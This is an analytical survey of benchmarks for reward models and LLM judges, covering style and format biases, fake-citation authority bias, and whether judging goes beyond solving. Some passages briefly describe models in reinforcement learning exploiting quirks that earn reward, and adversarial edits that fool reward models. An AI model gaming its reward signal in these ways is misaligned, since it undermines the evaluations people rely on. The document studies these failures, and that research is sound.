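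That gap persists in newer reward models of similar size. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changed how a reward model combines information from different parts of a response. Its version of Qwen3-8B scored 93.5% on easy comparisons, 76.8% on normal ones and 43.0% on hard ones.

### Why RM-Bench is more than a test of style

Skywork's hard accuracy was 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, though the style differences in code are slight. The concise version of a correct coding answer averages 503 tokens and the Markdown version 664, a ratio of 1.3, compared with more than 10 for chat. A small difference in style decided many of the coding verdicts, probably because the reward model detected little difference in content between the answers, rather than because its style bias is strongest in code.

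A rough calculation separates the two problems. Suppose that a reward model detects the error in a share $d$ of pairs. In the rest, it picks the more elaborate response with probability $q$, or guesses if the styles match. Then

$$\text{easy} = d + (1-d)\,q, \qquad \text{normal} = d + \frac{1-d}{2}, \qquad \text{hard} = d + (1-d)(1-q)$$

and the average of the three is $(1+d)/2$, whatever the value of $q$. Style bias moves points from the hard column to the easy one and leaves the average alone. The average depends only on how often the model detects the error.

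Skywork's average accuracy was 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. By this calculation, it detected the problem in about 91% of safety pairs, 39% of chat pairs, 21% of mathematics pairs and 9% of coding pairs. Completely removing its bias toward elaborate answers ($q = ½$) would have raised its hard accuracy on code from 30.7% to 54.5%, still not much better than guessing.

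The calculation is only approximate. It implies that normal accuracy should equal the average, but Skywork's was 4.6 points higher, which suggests that style sometimes outweighed an error that the model could detect when both responses had the same style. Even so, a reward model has to find mistakes in solutions to do well on the mathematics and coding parts of RM-Bench, so "style test" is too narrow a name for the benchmark.

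Liu and colleagues found separate evidence for the same conclusion. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives a response one score for correctness and another for verbosity, so it could in principle distinguish the two. Its correctness scores clearly separated right responses from wrong ones only on safety. On mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong responses largely overlapped.

Safety pairs also raise the overall average, because refusals are easy to tell apart from compliant answers and safety counts as much as each of the other three subjects. Without safety, Skywork's average falls from 70.1% to 61.5%. Liu and colleagues recommend RM-Bench for choosing reward models partly because its scores correlate moderately with the performance of models trained with those reward models.

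The benchmark controls style well but imperfectly. Wrong chat answers are about 16% longer than correct ones in both detailed styles, so even the "normal" comparisons there slightly favour a model that penalises length. The benchmark also varies only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues found a reward model that strongly preferred code with no explanation, which their three styles were not designed to measure.

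### Suites that cover many biases

Other researchers have tried to cover a wider range of biases, usually with less material for each. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) ran several judges on existing benchmarks, guessed at the causes of their mistakes, and tested each guess on new examples. They built EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs, around the six explanations that held up. The simplest is a preference for length. Another is *concreteness*, a preference for numbers, citations and technical terms. A third, *empty reference*, concerns requests such as "summarise this text" sent without any text. The good response asks for the text, and the bad one invents a text and summarises it.

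Outside the length set, no response in a pair is more than twice as long as the other, because a judge model tested in a trial started to become less accurate beyond that ratio. On the length set, GPT-4o was right 91.2% of the time, GPT-3.5 20.6% and LLaMA2-Chat-70B never. GPT-4o scored 86.9% over the whole benchmark but 50.0% on empty references. That second score comes from 13 pairs, so its margin of error is about 27 points either way. Park and colleagues describe their collection as a supporting benchmark and note that models in real use may not produce such deceptive answers.

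Their training experiment shows a further risk, which is that a score on such a test can greatly overstate a judge's improvement if some of its training data was made the same way as the test. They tuned a small Llama model as a judge on 268,000 human preferences, and then again with 8,504 extra pairs in which the bad response was attractive but wrong. They made about a third of the extra pairs with an adaptation of LLMBar's GPTInst method. The additions raised the judge's accuracy on GPTInst from 73.4% to 91.8%, above GPT-4o's 86.4%. On GPTOut, whose wrong answers are made by a different method, accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 60.6%. The judge also made real gains elsewhere, including a four-point rise in agreement with human votes on MT-Bench.

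Most of the tests in CALM, from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), do not need correct labels. A language model rewrites one answer in a pair, for example by padding it or adding a fake citation, and the *robustness rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same. To account for ordinary randomness, the researchers also have the judge repeat its verdict with nothing changed. GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its verdicts after padding, against 99.8% on a plain repeat. Changing an answer's emotional tone altered far more verdicts, mostly because judges marked down emotional answers. GPT-4-Turbo kept 65.3% of its verdicts and Claude 3.5 kept 66.0%.

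A judge with a high robustness rate isn't necessarily accurate, since one that picked the wrong answer every time, before and after the change, would score 100%. The rate also depends on how much the original answers differed in quality. For the padding test, Ye and colleagues paired a good answer with a clearly weaker one, and they suggest that bias had less effect on such pairs because it could not outweigh the difference in quality. GPT-4o's 97.7% may therefore be a poor guide to how it would handle padding when the answers are closer in quality.

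In reWordBench, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of change to items from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. Some changes are mechanical, such as extra quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate noise found in real text, such as typing errors or a paraphrase. Most apply to both responses, so the better one should stay better even if both look worse.

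RewardBench's mathematics pairs let a model identify the correct solution by its format. The correct solution always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a leading reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Nothing else had changed, so the format must have decided the verdict on at least 22 of every 100 pairs. The model could still do much of the task without this clue, but its original score did not measure how well it checked mathematics.

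The damage extended beyond mathematics. Of the seven conventional reward models in the study, the one that scored highest on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. A reward model that the researchers trained in the standard way dropped from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning items, averaged over the changes. Paraphrasing lowered its score by only 4.9 points, so most of the loss came from stranger edits, some of them deliberately hostile, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of correct code. For reward models used on ordinary text, these edits are less of a concern than paraphrases. They become more important in reinforcement learning, where a model in training can discover any quirk that earns reward.

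These suites test only for biases that their builders thought of. *BiasScope* (2026) tries to get around this by starting from a list of known biases and automatically searching for new ones in a given judge.

### Separating bias from error

When a judge prefers a long wrong answer to a short correct one, it may have seen the error and been won over by the length anyway. It may also have missed the error entirely. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, put this distinction at the centre of their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. In their terms, a verdict should depend only on the quality of the responses, $Q$. In practice it may also depend on irrelevant features of the responses, $Z$, and on the surrounding context, $C$:

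$$\text{verdict} = f(Q, Z, C)$$

A judge is *biased* if changes in $Z$ or $C$ systematically alter its verdicts while $Q$ stays the same. It makes an *error* if it misjudges $Q$. In one of their examples, a response states that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that accepts this has made an arithmetic error rather than shown a preference for a style of prose.

Zhou and colleagues argue that, by this standard, some tests in the earlier suites are mislabeled as tests of bias. CALM counts the neglect of logical errors as a bias. EvalBiasBench does the same with "familiar knowledge", a judge's preference for a well-known fact or the usual reading of an idiom over the response that fits the instruction. The criticism seems fair for CALM's logical errors but less clearly so for familiar knowledge, since a consistent preference for familiar text could be a bias even if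 it works through a misunderstanding.

JudgeBiasBench covers 12 biases, from length and flattery to mentions of race or gender. For each bias, the researchers sampled 500 pairs with human preference labels and added the irrelevant feature. A strong model then removed pairs in which the addition had reversed the true preference. The measure counts only pairs that the judge got right before the change, so, unlike with CALM, a judge can't raise its score by being consistently wrong.

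This improves the measurement but does not completely separate the two causes, because some of the judge's correct verdicts are lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. Suppose two judges have the same mild preference for long answers, but one has less knowledge of the subject. That judge will change more verdicts after padding, so it will look more biased even though its preference for length is no stronger.

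Results from October 2026 suggest that strong judges now resist simple differences in style quite well. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model to make wrong answers look more convincing and, in some cases, to weaken the correct ones. Each new test has 500 pairs of answers. In the formatting test, wrong solutions to mathematics problems have headings and typeset equations, while correct ones are in plain text. In the confidence test, wrong answers are worded assertively and correct ones tentatively. In the authority test, wrong answers cite invented studies. The paper also reuses an older test in which the wrong answers are long.

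| Judge, ordinary prompt | Long wrong answers | Formatting | Confidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 91.2% | 92.8% | 51.0% |

These accuracies cover only the altered pairs. Without scores on the originals, a low accuracy could in principle mean that the judge couldn't identify the correct answer even without the alteration. This is unlikely for the authority test, because its questions come from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, as do those of the confidence test, on which all three judges scored above 92%. The judges seem able to identify most of the correct answers, but in many cases they choose the wrong answer when it has a citation.

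A fake citation also differs from a bold heading in that real citations are evidence, so a judge that can't look one up has some reason to give it weight. Yin and colleagues found that a warning about authority bias in the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Having the judge review its own verdict for bias afterwards helped less. Of the 106 pairs that Claude had got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28. In the typical failed review, Claude recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question.

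## Reasoning splits drawn from easy mathematics and code

A judge that ignores style still has to recognise which answer is correct. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, which tests this on mathematics and code. Its 2,985 pairs cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Reasoning is the largest section, with 1,431 pairs. (Some later papers swap this figure with the 740 pairs of the safety section.)

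All the reasoning pairs come from two older collections of fairly easy questions, one of school mathematics competition problems and one of short programming exercises. Many models soon scored above 90% on the mathematics or the programming part, but because of how the pairs were made, it is not certain what those scores measure.

### Who wrote the answers

| Part | Pairs | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
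|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, from PRM800K | 447 | A reference solution written by a person | A solution by a fine-tuned GPT-4 that contains an error |
| Code, from HumanEvalPack | 984 | A working program | The same program with a bug put into it |

In the mathematics pairs, knowing whether a person or a language model wrote a solution is enough to infer its label. Any feature that distinguishes a person's textbook solution from a model's output, such as length, number of steps or presentation of the final answer, is therefore a style confound. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the formats in the reasoning section may contain "spurious correlations".

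The code pairs largely avoid this problem, because the two programs usually differ by only one or two tokens and so have nearly the same length and layout. However, the exercises and their solutions have been public for years, so a model could recognise the familiar program and mark down the altered copy without working out what the change does. The 984 pairs also provide less evidence than 984 separate exercises would. They consist of 164 exercises, each in six programming languages, and a model that understands an exercise in Java probably understands it in Go.

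Mathematics and code each make up half of the reasoning score, so one mathematics pair counts as much as 2.2 code pairs. A shortcut in the mathematics pairs therefore has a large effect on that score.

### Why a small reward model beat GPT-4

ArmoRM, the best reward model in the original results, has 8 billion parameters and scored 98.7% on the mathematics pairs. GPT-4, acting as a judge, scored 76.3% on the same pairs but was slightly ahead of ArmoRM on code.

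| Model | Mathematics | Code, all six languages |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| OpenAssistant reward model, 1.4B | 95.1% | 60.0% |
| Archangel (tuned Pythia), 1.4B | 77.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 76.3% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 97.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.1% | 96.3% |
| Beaver-7B reward model | 8.7% | 60.5% |

The two smallest models in the table, with 1.4 billion parameters each, score higher than GPT-4 on competition mathematics but do little or no better than guessing at detecting a bug planted in a short program. It is therefore hard to believe that reward models score higher simply because they are better than general-purpose judges at checking mathematics.

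Beaver-7B preferred the correct solution in only 8.7% of the 447 pairs. Guessing would score close to 50%, give or take about 5 points, so the model must be able to tell the two kinds of solution apart and prefer the wrong kind. Another reward model, built on OpenLLaMA, scored 10.7%, and it too was only slightly above chance on code. Some visible feature must separate the correct solutions from the wrong ones, and different reward models have learned to score it up or down.

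The format swap by Wu and colleagues showed that part of that feature is the format of the final answer. The same feature could have led the general-purpose judges to prefer the wrong solutions. Those solutions came from a model related to GPT-4, and judges of that period often favoured fuller, model-like answers. This would explain why Claude 3 Sonnet scored 49.8% on the mathematics pairs and 88% on code, although nobody has tested the explanation directly on these judges.

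A reward model may also do well because it was trained on the same problems, or on pairs made in the same way, an advantage that wouldn't carry over to new material. Malik and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this when they compared scores on RewardBench with scores on its successor. The two sets of scores agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which the team read as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version. This explanation overlaps with the style shortcut, because a model trained on human solutions paired with faulty model solutions can easily learn the difference in style.

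Real skill probably explains some of the high scores too. The reward model in the swap experiment still got most pairs right when the format pointed to the wrong answer. ArmoRM got 96% of the code pairs right, where format doesn't help, though it may have recognised some of the programs. The style shortcut has the strongest evidence, since it is the only one of the three explanations that also accounts for scores near 10%.

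### RewardMATH: one correct solution against nine wrong ones

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes RewardBench's mathematics pairs because correct and wrong solutions look different and each problem has only one wrong solution. A reward model may rank the correct solution above that wrong one because of some quirk in the wrong one, but fail to do so with other wrong solutions. The paper's project page calls this a hasty generalization, a conclusion drawn from too few cases.

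The replacement, RewardMATH, addresses both points. GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution so that it no longer reads like a textbook. The reward model must then score it above nine wrong solutions written by various models, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time.

*AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of models for mathematics, contrasts scores of over 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs with scores of about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. RewardMATH requires the correct solution to outscore nine wrong ones instead of one, but that can't explain the whole drop. If a reward model had a 95% chance of scoring the correct solution above each wrong one, and the nine comparisons were independent, it would get all nine right 63% of the time ($0.95^9$). The expected figure should be even higher, because a correct solution that outscores one wrong solution is more likely to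 outscore the others. A score of 30% therefore implies that the reward models were much worse at the individual comparisons once the correct solution no longer looked distinctive and the wrong ones were more varied.

The redesign leaves some of the style confound in place. Every correct solution has passed through GPT-4, while the wrong ones come from many models, so a reward model that favors GPT-4's prose would have an advantage. The low scores suggest that few reward models benefited from this in 2024, but a developer could train one to exploit it.

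### What a judge can score by solving the question

A benchmark with easy questions is limited even if it has no style confound. A judge can solve the problem itself and pick whichever of the two final answers matches its own, without reading either solution.

Suppose that a judge solves a share $s$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy on pairs is

$$\text{accuracy} = s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

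A judge that solves 95% of the questions scores 97.5% without checking a single argument. Now suppose that the judge can also find the error by reading the solutions in a share $c$ of the questions it can't solve. Its accuracy becomes

$$\text{accuracy} = s + (1-s)\left(c + \frac{1-c}{2}\right)$$

The ability to check arguments can then add at most $(1-s)/2$ to the score.

| Questions the judge can solve | Accuracy if it can't check arguments | Accuracy if it checks them perfectly | Difference |
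|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 100% | 25 points |
| 80% | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 95% | 97.5% | 100% | 2.5 points |

On 447 pairs, a judge that solves 95% of the questions and has to guess on the rest, because it can't check the arguments, would make about 11 mistakes. A judge that could check the arguments on half of the remaining questions would make about 6. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

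This matters because people mostly want a judge for answers that they, and often the judge, can't easily produce. If a judge succeeds by solving the problems itself, that is good evidence that it can judge answers in school mathematics, but weak evidence that it can judge research mathematics, long proofs or anything else where it has no answer of its own to compare.

Two sets of results support the link between solving and judging. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and found a correlation of 0.83 between their scores on RewardMATH and on MATH, the collection of competition problems that is the source of the RewardBench pairs. With only eight models, a 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.97. The method also uses a model's own confidence as the reward, so part of the correlation may be built into the method.

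The other evidence comes from reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on the same data but from different starting models. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, compared with 69.9% for one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 61.7% for one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The starting models rank in the same order at solving problems. *AceMath* reports that they solved 75.5%, 65.7% and 51.9% of MATH, respectively. The gap between the first two reward models is too small to be reliable, but the first scored about as well as the second with a tenth of the parameters.

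GPT-4o does not fit the formula nearly as well. An August 2024 version solved 81.1% of MATH, which should give about 90.6% on the pairs, but the May version scored only 72.5% on RewardBench. The problems in the pairs may be harder than average, because the fine-tuned GPT-4 got each of them wrong, but this would explain the whole gap only if GPT-4o could solve just 45% of them. It seems more likely that GPT-4o often didn't use its ability to solve the problem, or that the wrong solution persuaded it, as happened with GPT-4 on elementary questions in the MT-Bench experiments. The formula is best read as the score a judge can get by solving each problem first and trusting its own result.

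### Hard pairs from easy questions

RM-Bench seems to show that easy questions can make a hard test. Malik and colleagues describe it as using the same pool of prompts as RewardBench, yet the best reward model in the original RM-Bench study, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged only 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Malik and colleagues also ran 14 reasonably good reward models of their own on both benchmarks. These models scored between 76% and 89% overall on RewardBench but between 66% and 71% on RM-Bench.

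Selection is part of the explanation. RM-Bench required both a correct and a wrong answer from GPT-4o to each mathematics or coding problem, so it left out the problems that GPT-4o always got right. The remaining questions are harder than the collections they come from.

The pairs themselves are also harder. Both answers have the same author, so style no longer identifies the correct one, and the errors are genuine mistakes, whereas RewardBench's coding errors were planted in working programs. Results from the factuality part of RewardBench 2 suggest that planted errors may be easier to spot. Malik and colleagues collected some wrong answers from models that were trying to answer correctly and others from models told to include subtle errors. Reward models were worse at detecting the first kind.

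The difficulty of a question differs from the difficulty of judging a pair of answers to it. Even if the question is very hard, the pair is easy to judge when the wrong answer breaks off halfway through or contradicts itself. A pair can be hard to judge on an easy question if both answers look equally careful and one contains a slip in the middle.

A hard pair built on an easy question is hard only for a judge that doesn't solve the question. Skywork's reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which, according to *AceMath*, solves 51.9% of MATH and 72.6% of the original Python exercises behind HumanEvalPack. If the reward model could use all of that ability, the solve-or-guess formula would predict about 76% on mathematics and 86% on code, even if it did no checking. On RM-Bench, it scored 15 and 32 points lower, respectively. The selection of harder problems explains some of the shortfall.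 Another likely cause is that Llama solves problems by writing out the steps, whereas the reward model has to produce a score without writing anything.

RM-Bench shows that easy math and code problems can make a hard test for reward models of 2024, but the test may not stay hard for judges that work out the answer before giving a verdict. Once such a judge can solve nearly all the problems, it will score high however carefully the right and wrong answers are paired, unless reading the wrong answer leads it to abandon its own correct one.

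### RewardBench 2: new questions and four answers

RewardBench 2 changes both the questions and the format. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished messages from users of WildChat, a service that collects chatbot conversations with users' consent. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. This guards against testing reward models on questions they were trained on, and against the benchmark predicting performance on other tests because it contains their questions.

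Five of the six domains set one correct answer against three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It responds to a slightly altered version of the question |
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a false statement |
| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request it should refuse, in whole or in part |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the wrong result |
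| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks an explicit rule, such as "use an emoji at the end of every sentence" |
| Ties | 102 | It is false, on a question with several equally good answers |

The Ties domain includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every incorrect one, without scoring red much higher than green. Its result in this domain therefore depends partly on whether the gap in scores between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. In the instruction-following domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise a well-written answer that breaks the instruction might be compared with a poor one that follows it, and it would be unclear which should score higher.

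For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers to each question from each of eight models and took the most common result as provisionally correct. A small Llama model then checked which answers matched it. These matches were unreliable because real users' questions allow different units, rounding and forms of answer, so people checked every item by hand, which makes the labels more trustworthy than a plain majority vote. The procedure probably still favours questions that strong models of 2024 could usually solve, because on harder questions the most common result is more often wrong and the item fails the check.

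Many of the questions are not hard. They range from school geometry to university calculus and chemistry, and one published example is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The wrong answers are "obtuse", and one gives the reason that 80° is greater than 90°. The questions are new, but a judge that can solve them has little need to follow the arguments in the answers.

### How much harder RewardBench 2 is

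Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The 14 models that Malik and colleagues trained average 63.8% and 82.9%, respectively. Part of this 19-point gap comes from the format, because guessing succeeds less often with four answers than with two. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, it must know about 66% of the answers to score 82.9% on pairs, and it would then score about 74% with four answers. On that assumption, the format accounts for a little under half of the drop. It would account for more if reward models rank answers by noisy scores, because the correct answer must then outscore three wrong answers instead of one.

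The published results also show that the drop is uneven.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 77.6% | 66.3% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5% | 89.8% | 61.9% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 76.5% | 74.9% | 41.9% | 86.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 62.8% | 42.5% | 96.2% |

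On RewardBench 2, the best reward models score close to the maximum on Focus and Safety, and the lowest scores are on precise instructions. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so mathematics makes up only a sixth of it, and a low total does not by itself indicate weak reasoning.

On mathematics, the ranking that looked odd in RewardBench has partly reversed. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the best conventional reward model in the table of leading results by 12 points, well beyond the margin of error for 183 questions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash also beats it, with 85.2%, but Claude Opus 4 does not. The judges had a slight advantage, because Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting them, ranking all four answers together or rating each one separately, and reported whichever worked better. Even so, one would expect a strong general-purpose model to lead once a human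 textbook style no longer marks the correct answer.

RewardBench 2 uses new questions, which better protect it against training on them, but its mathematics answers were easier for the older Skywork reward model to tell apart than RM-Bench's. The model scored 62.8% on RewardBench 2's mathematics, with four answers per question. By the solve-or-guess calculation, that score corresponds to knowing about half of the items, compared with about 21% on RM-Bench.

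## JudgeBench: response pairs labelled by checking the final answer

JudgeBench (Tan et al., 2024) starts from hard questions and keeps only those that a strong model, GPT-4o, answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The idea is that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### From a question to a pair

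The method needs questions with known answers and a program that can check responses against them. GPT-4o answers each question several times. It wrote five responses to each of the 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The program marks every response right or wrong, and the researchers drop any question on which all the responses got the same mark. From the remaining questions, they pair a right response with a wrong one.

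One pair concerns the capacity of a noisy communication channel, which is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

where $S$ is the power of the signal and $N$ the power of the noise. The noise has a power of 1, and the question limits the power at the *output* to 2. The output contains both signal and noise, so the signal can have a power of at most 1, and the capacity is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. The wrong response treats the whole output power as signal and gets ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits. It uses the right formula and does the arithmetic correctly. To reject it, a judge has to notice which quantity the limit applies to, or work out the answer itself.

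Some responses failed the automatic check only because of their format. GPT-4o had to end each multiple-choice response by writing its chosen letter five times, so that the program could find it. In a question about jaw muscles, it chose the right option but wrote "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII", and the program marked it wrong. A judge could get a pair containing that response right by noticing the typo. So GPT-4o-mini also compared each response with the answer key, and the researchers discarded any response on which the two checks disagreed. On the multiple-choice questions, the checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's responses.

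### Why one model writes both responses

Tan and colleagues took both responses in each pair from the same model, although it would have been easier to take right answers from one model and wrong answers from another. They decided against mixing models because a weaker model's mistakes may be obvious and its style may reveal which response it wrote. Judges also tend to favour their own responses, which is hard to correct for when several models contribute.

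Because the same model wrote both responses in each pair, the right and wrong responses look much alike, averaging 562 and 561 tokens respectively. Li and colleagues found that the right response was longer in 49.7% of the 181 pairs whose responses differ in length by more than about 15%. A judge that always chose the longer response would therefore do no better than chance. In this respect, JudgeBench is a clear improvement on RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

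Equal length doesn't rule out subtler clues. For example, a model may write more hesitantly when a solution is going wrong, and a judge could notice this without finding the mistake. RM-Bench has the same weakness, since it also takes both answers in its mathematics and coding pairs from GPT-4o.

### The questions

| Split | Pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | MMLU-Pro: college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options |
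| Reasoning | 98 | LiveBench: logic and spatial puzzles |
| Mathematics | 56 | LiveBench: problems from competitions such as the AMC 12, an American high-school contest |
| Coding | 42 | LiveCodeBench: programming contest problems, checked by running tests |

The filter removes most questions. For the knowledge split, the researchers drew 100 questions from each of the 14 subjects, and GPT-4o's five responses included both right and wrong answers for only 347 of the 1,400. They kept 11 pairs per subject.

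LiveBench regularly adds new questions so that models can't have trained on them, and LiveCodeBench was designed with the same aim. JudgeBench benefits less from this as time passes, because its 350 pairs are fixed and public.

### Results from 2024 and early 2025

Tan and colleagues tried two main prompts. With the plain one, the judge only picks the better response. With the fuller one, taken from Arena-Hard, the judge first writes its own answer, then compares both responses with it and gives a verdict. Judges in this table used the fuller prompt unless marked otherwise. Scores are swapped-order accuracies, with the allowance for ties described earlier.

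| Judge or reward model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
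| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.3% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 33.3% | 40.9% |

The top three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. The others score far lower, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest general-purpose models of 2024. These scores are now out of date. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both reached 93.1% with single-order scoring.

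The overall score gives each pair equal weight, so knowledge makes up 44% of it. At high effort, o3-mini got 67 pairs wrong, 50 of them knowledge pairs. GPT-4o with the fuller prompt made 76 errors on knowledge, 45 on reasoning and 17 on coding, while o3-mini made 50, 10 and none. Longer reasoning helps more with a logic puzzle than with a question about virology or law, where a judge may lack the fact it needs. Some of o3-mini's 50 knowledge errors probably also reflect faulty labels, which are most common in the knowledge split.

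Four of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested got exactly half of the 42 coding pairs right, and the fifth got 23 right. So there is no evidence that any of them could recognise a correct contest program.

### Why many judges scored below 50%

Most models trained specifically as judges scored between 13% and 40%. Tan and colleagues describe these scores as significantly below the random baseline of 50%, but a judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would score 25%, which is the fairer comparison. Most of the low scores come from verdicts that changed with the order of the responses or picked no winner.

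| Trained judge | Score | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts | Ties and unusable verdicts, out of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 13.1% | 29.1% | 541 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.1% | 59.7% | 72 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% | 73 |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% | 0 |

PandaLM scored below a judge that flips a coin because it declared a tie in 479 of 700 judgments and gave no usable verdict in another 62. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Mistral model came close to a hypothetical judge that always picks the first response. With the plain prompt, it chose the first response 624 of 700 times and scored 7.4%. With the fuller prompt, it declared a tie 618 times and scored 6.6%.

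PandaLM and JudgeLM were also limited to 2,048 tokens at once, which was often too few for the question and both responses. The researchers cut the beginnings of the responses to make them fit, since the final answers usually come at the end. As a result, these judges sometimes received a conclusion without the argument for it.

The scoring rule also distorts the comparison between judges and reward models, because random guessing gives a reward model a higher score than it gives a judge. This difference accounts for much of the gap between Skywork's 8B reward model, which scored 62.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model it was built from, which scored 40.9% as a judge. Tan and colleagues point out this gap and conclude that reward models generally outperform LLM judges.

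Skywork also trained the "critic" in the table above, a judge built from the same Llama model, which allows a fairer comparison. The critic never returned a tie or an unusable verdict, so the formula given earlier applies. Its average single-order accuracy comes to 62.9%, almost the same as the reward model's 62.3%. The reward model appears to lead the critic by nine points only because swapping the responses can't change its verdict.

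### Does judging go beyond solving?

Choosing between two answers ought to be easier than finding the answer from scratch. To test this, Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges. Each cell in this table gives the solving score first, then the judging score.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
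| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% | 64.6% / 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 67.9% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% | 57.7% / 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% | 54.6% / 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% | 40.3% / 47.1% |

(The paper lists 63.27% as Llama's solving score in mathematics and 67.86% as its score in reasoning. These must be the wrong way round, because 63.27% of 56 questions is not a whole number.)

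Overall, the two sets of scores are close and rank the four models in the same order. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge a pair is highly correlated with its ability to solve the problem. Four models is a small sample, but the result fits the evidence from RewardMATH and RewardBench 2.

The closeness of the percentages is partly a coincidence, since a solver needs to be right once and a judge twice. Take again a judge that can only solve the question or guess. If it solves a share $s$ of the questions, and the same ones each time, its swapped-order accuracy is

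$$s + \frac{1-s}{4}$$

If it solves the question afresh for each order, and success in one order doesn't make success in the other more likely, its accuracy is

$$\left(\frac{1+s}{2}\right)^2$$

For GPT-4o, with $s$ = 54.6%, these come to 66% and 60%, but it scored 56.6%. The other three models also scored two to five points below the lower of their two figures. The overall scores therefore show no sign that these judges gained anything by reading the arguments. Reading them may even have lowered the scores slightly, perhaps because a judge's own wrong answer sometimes matched the wrong response.

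The results differ by subject. In mathematics, the same calculation gives maximum scores of 69% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini, but they scored 75.0% and 64.3%. Both exceeded the maximum, as we would expect if the judges found some errors by reading, but 56 pairs are too few to be conclusive. In coding, all four models were much worse at judging than at solving problems. Gemini wrote working programs for 64.3% of the problems, but as a judge it scored about the same as random guessing.

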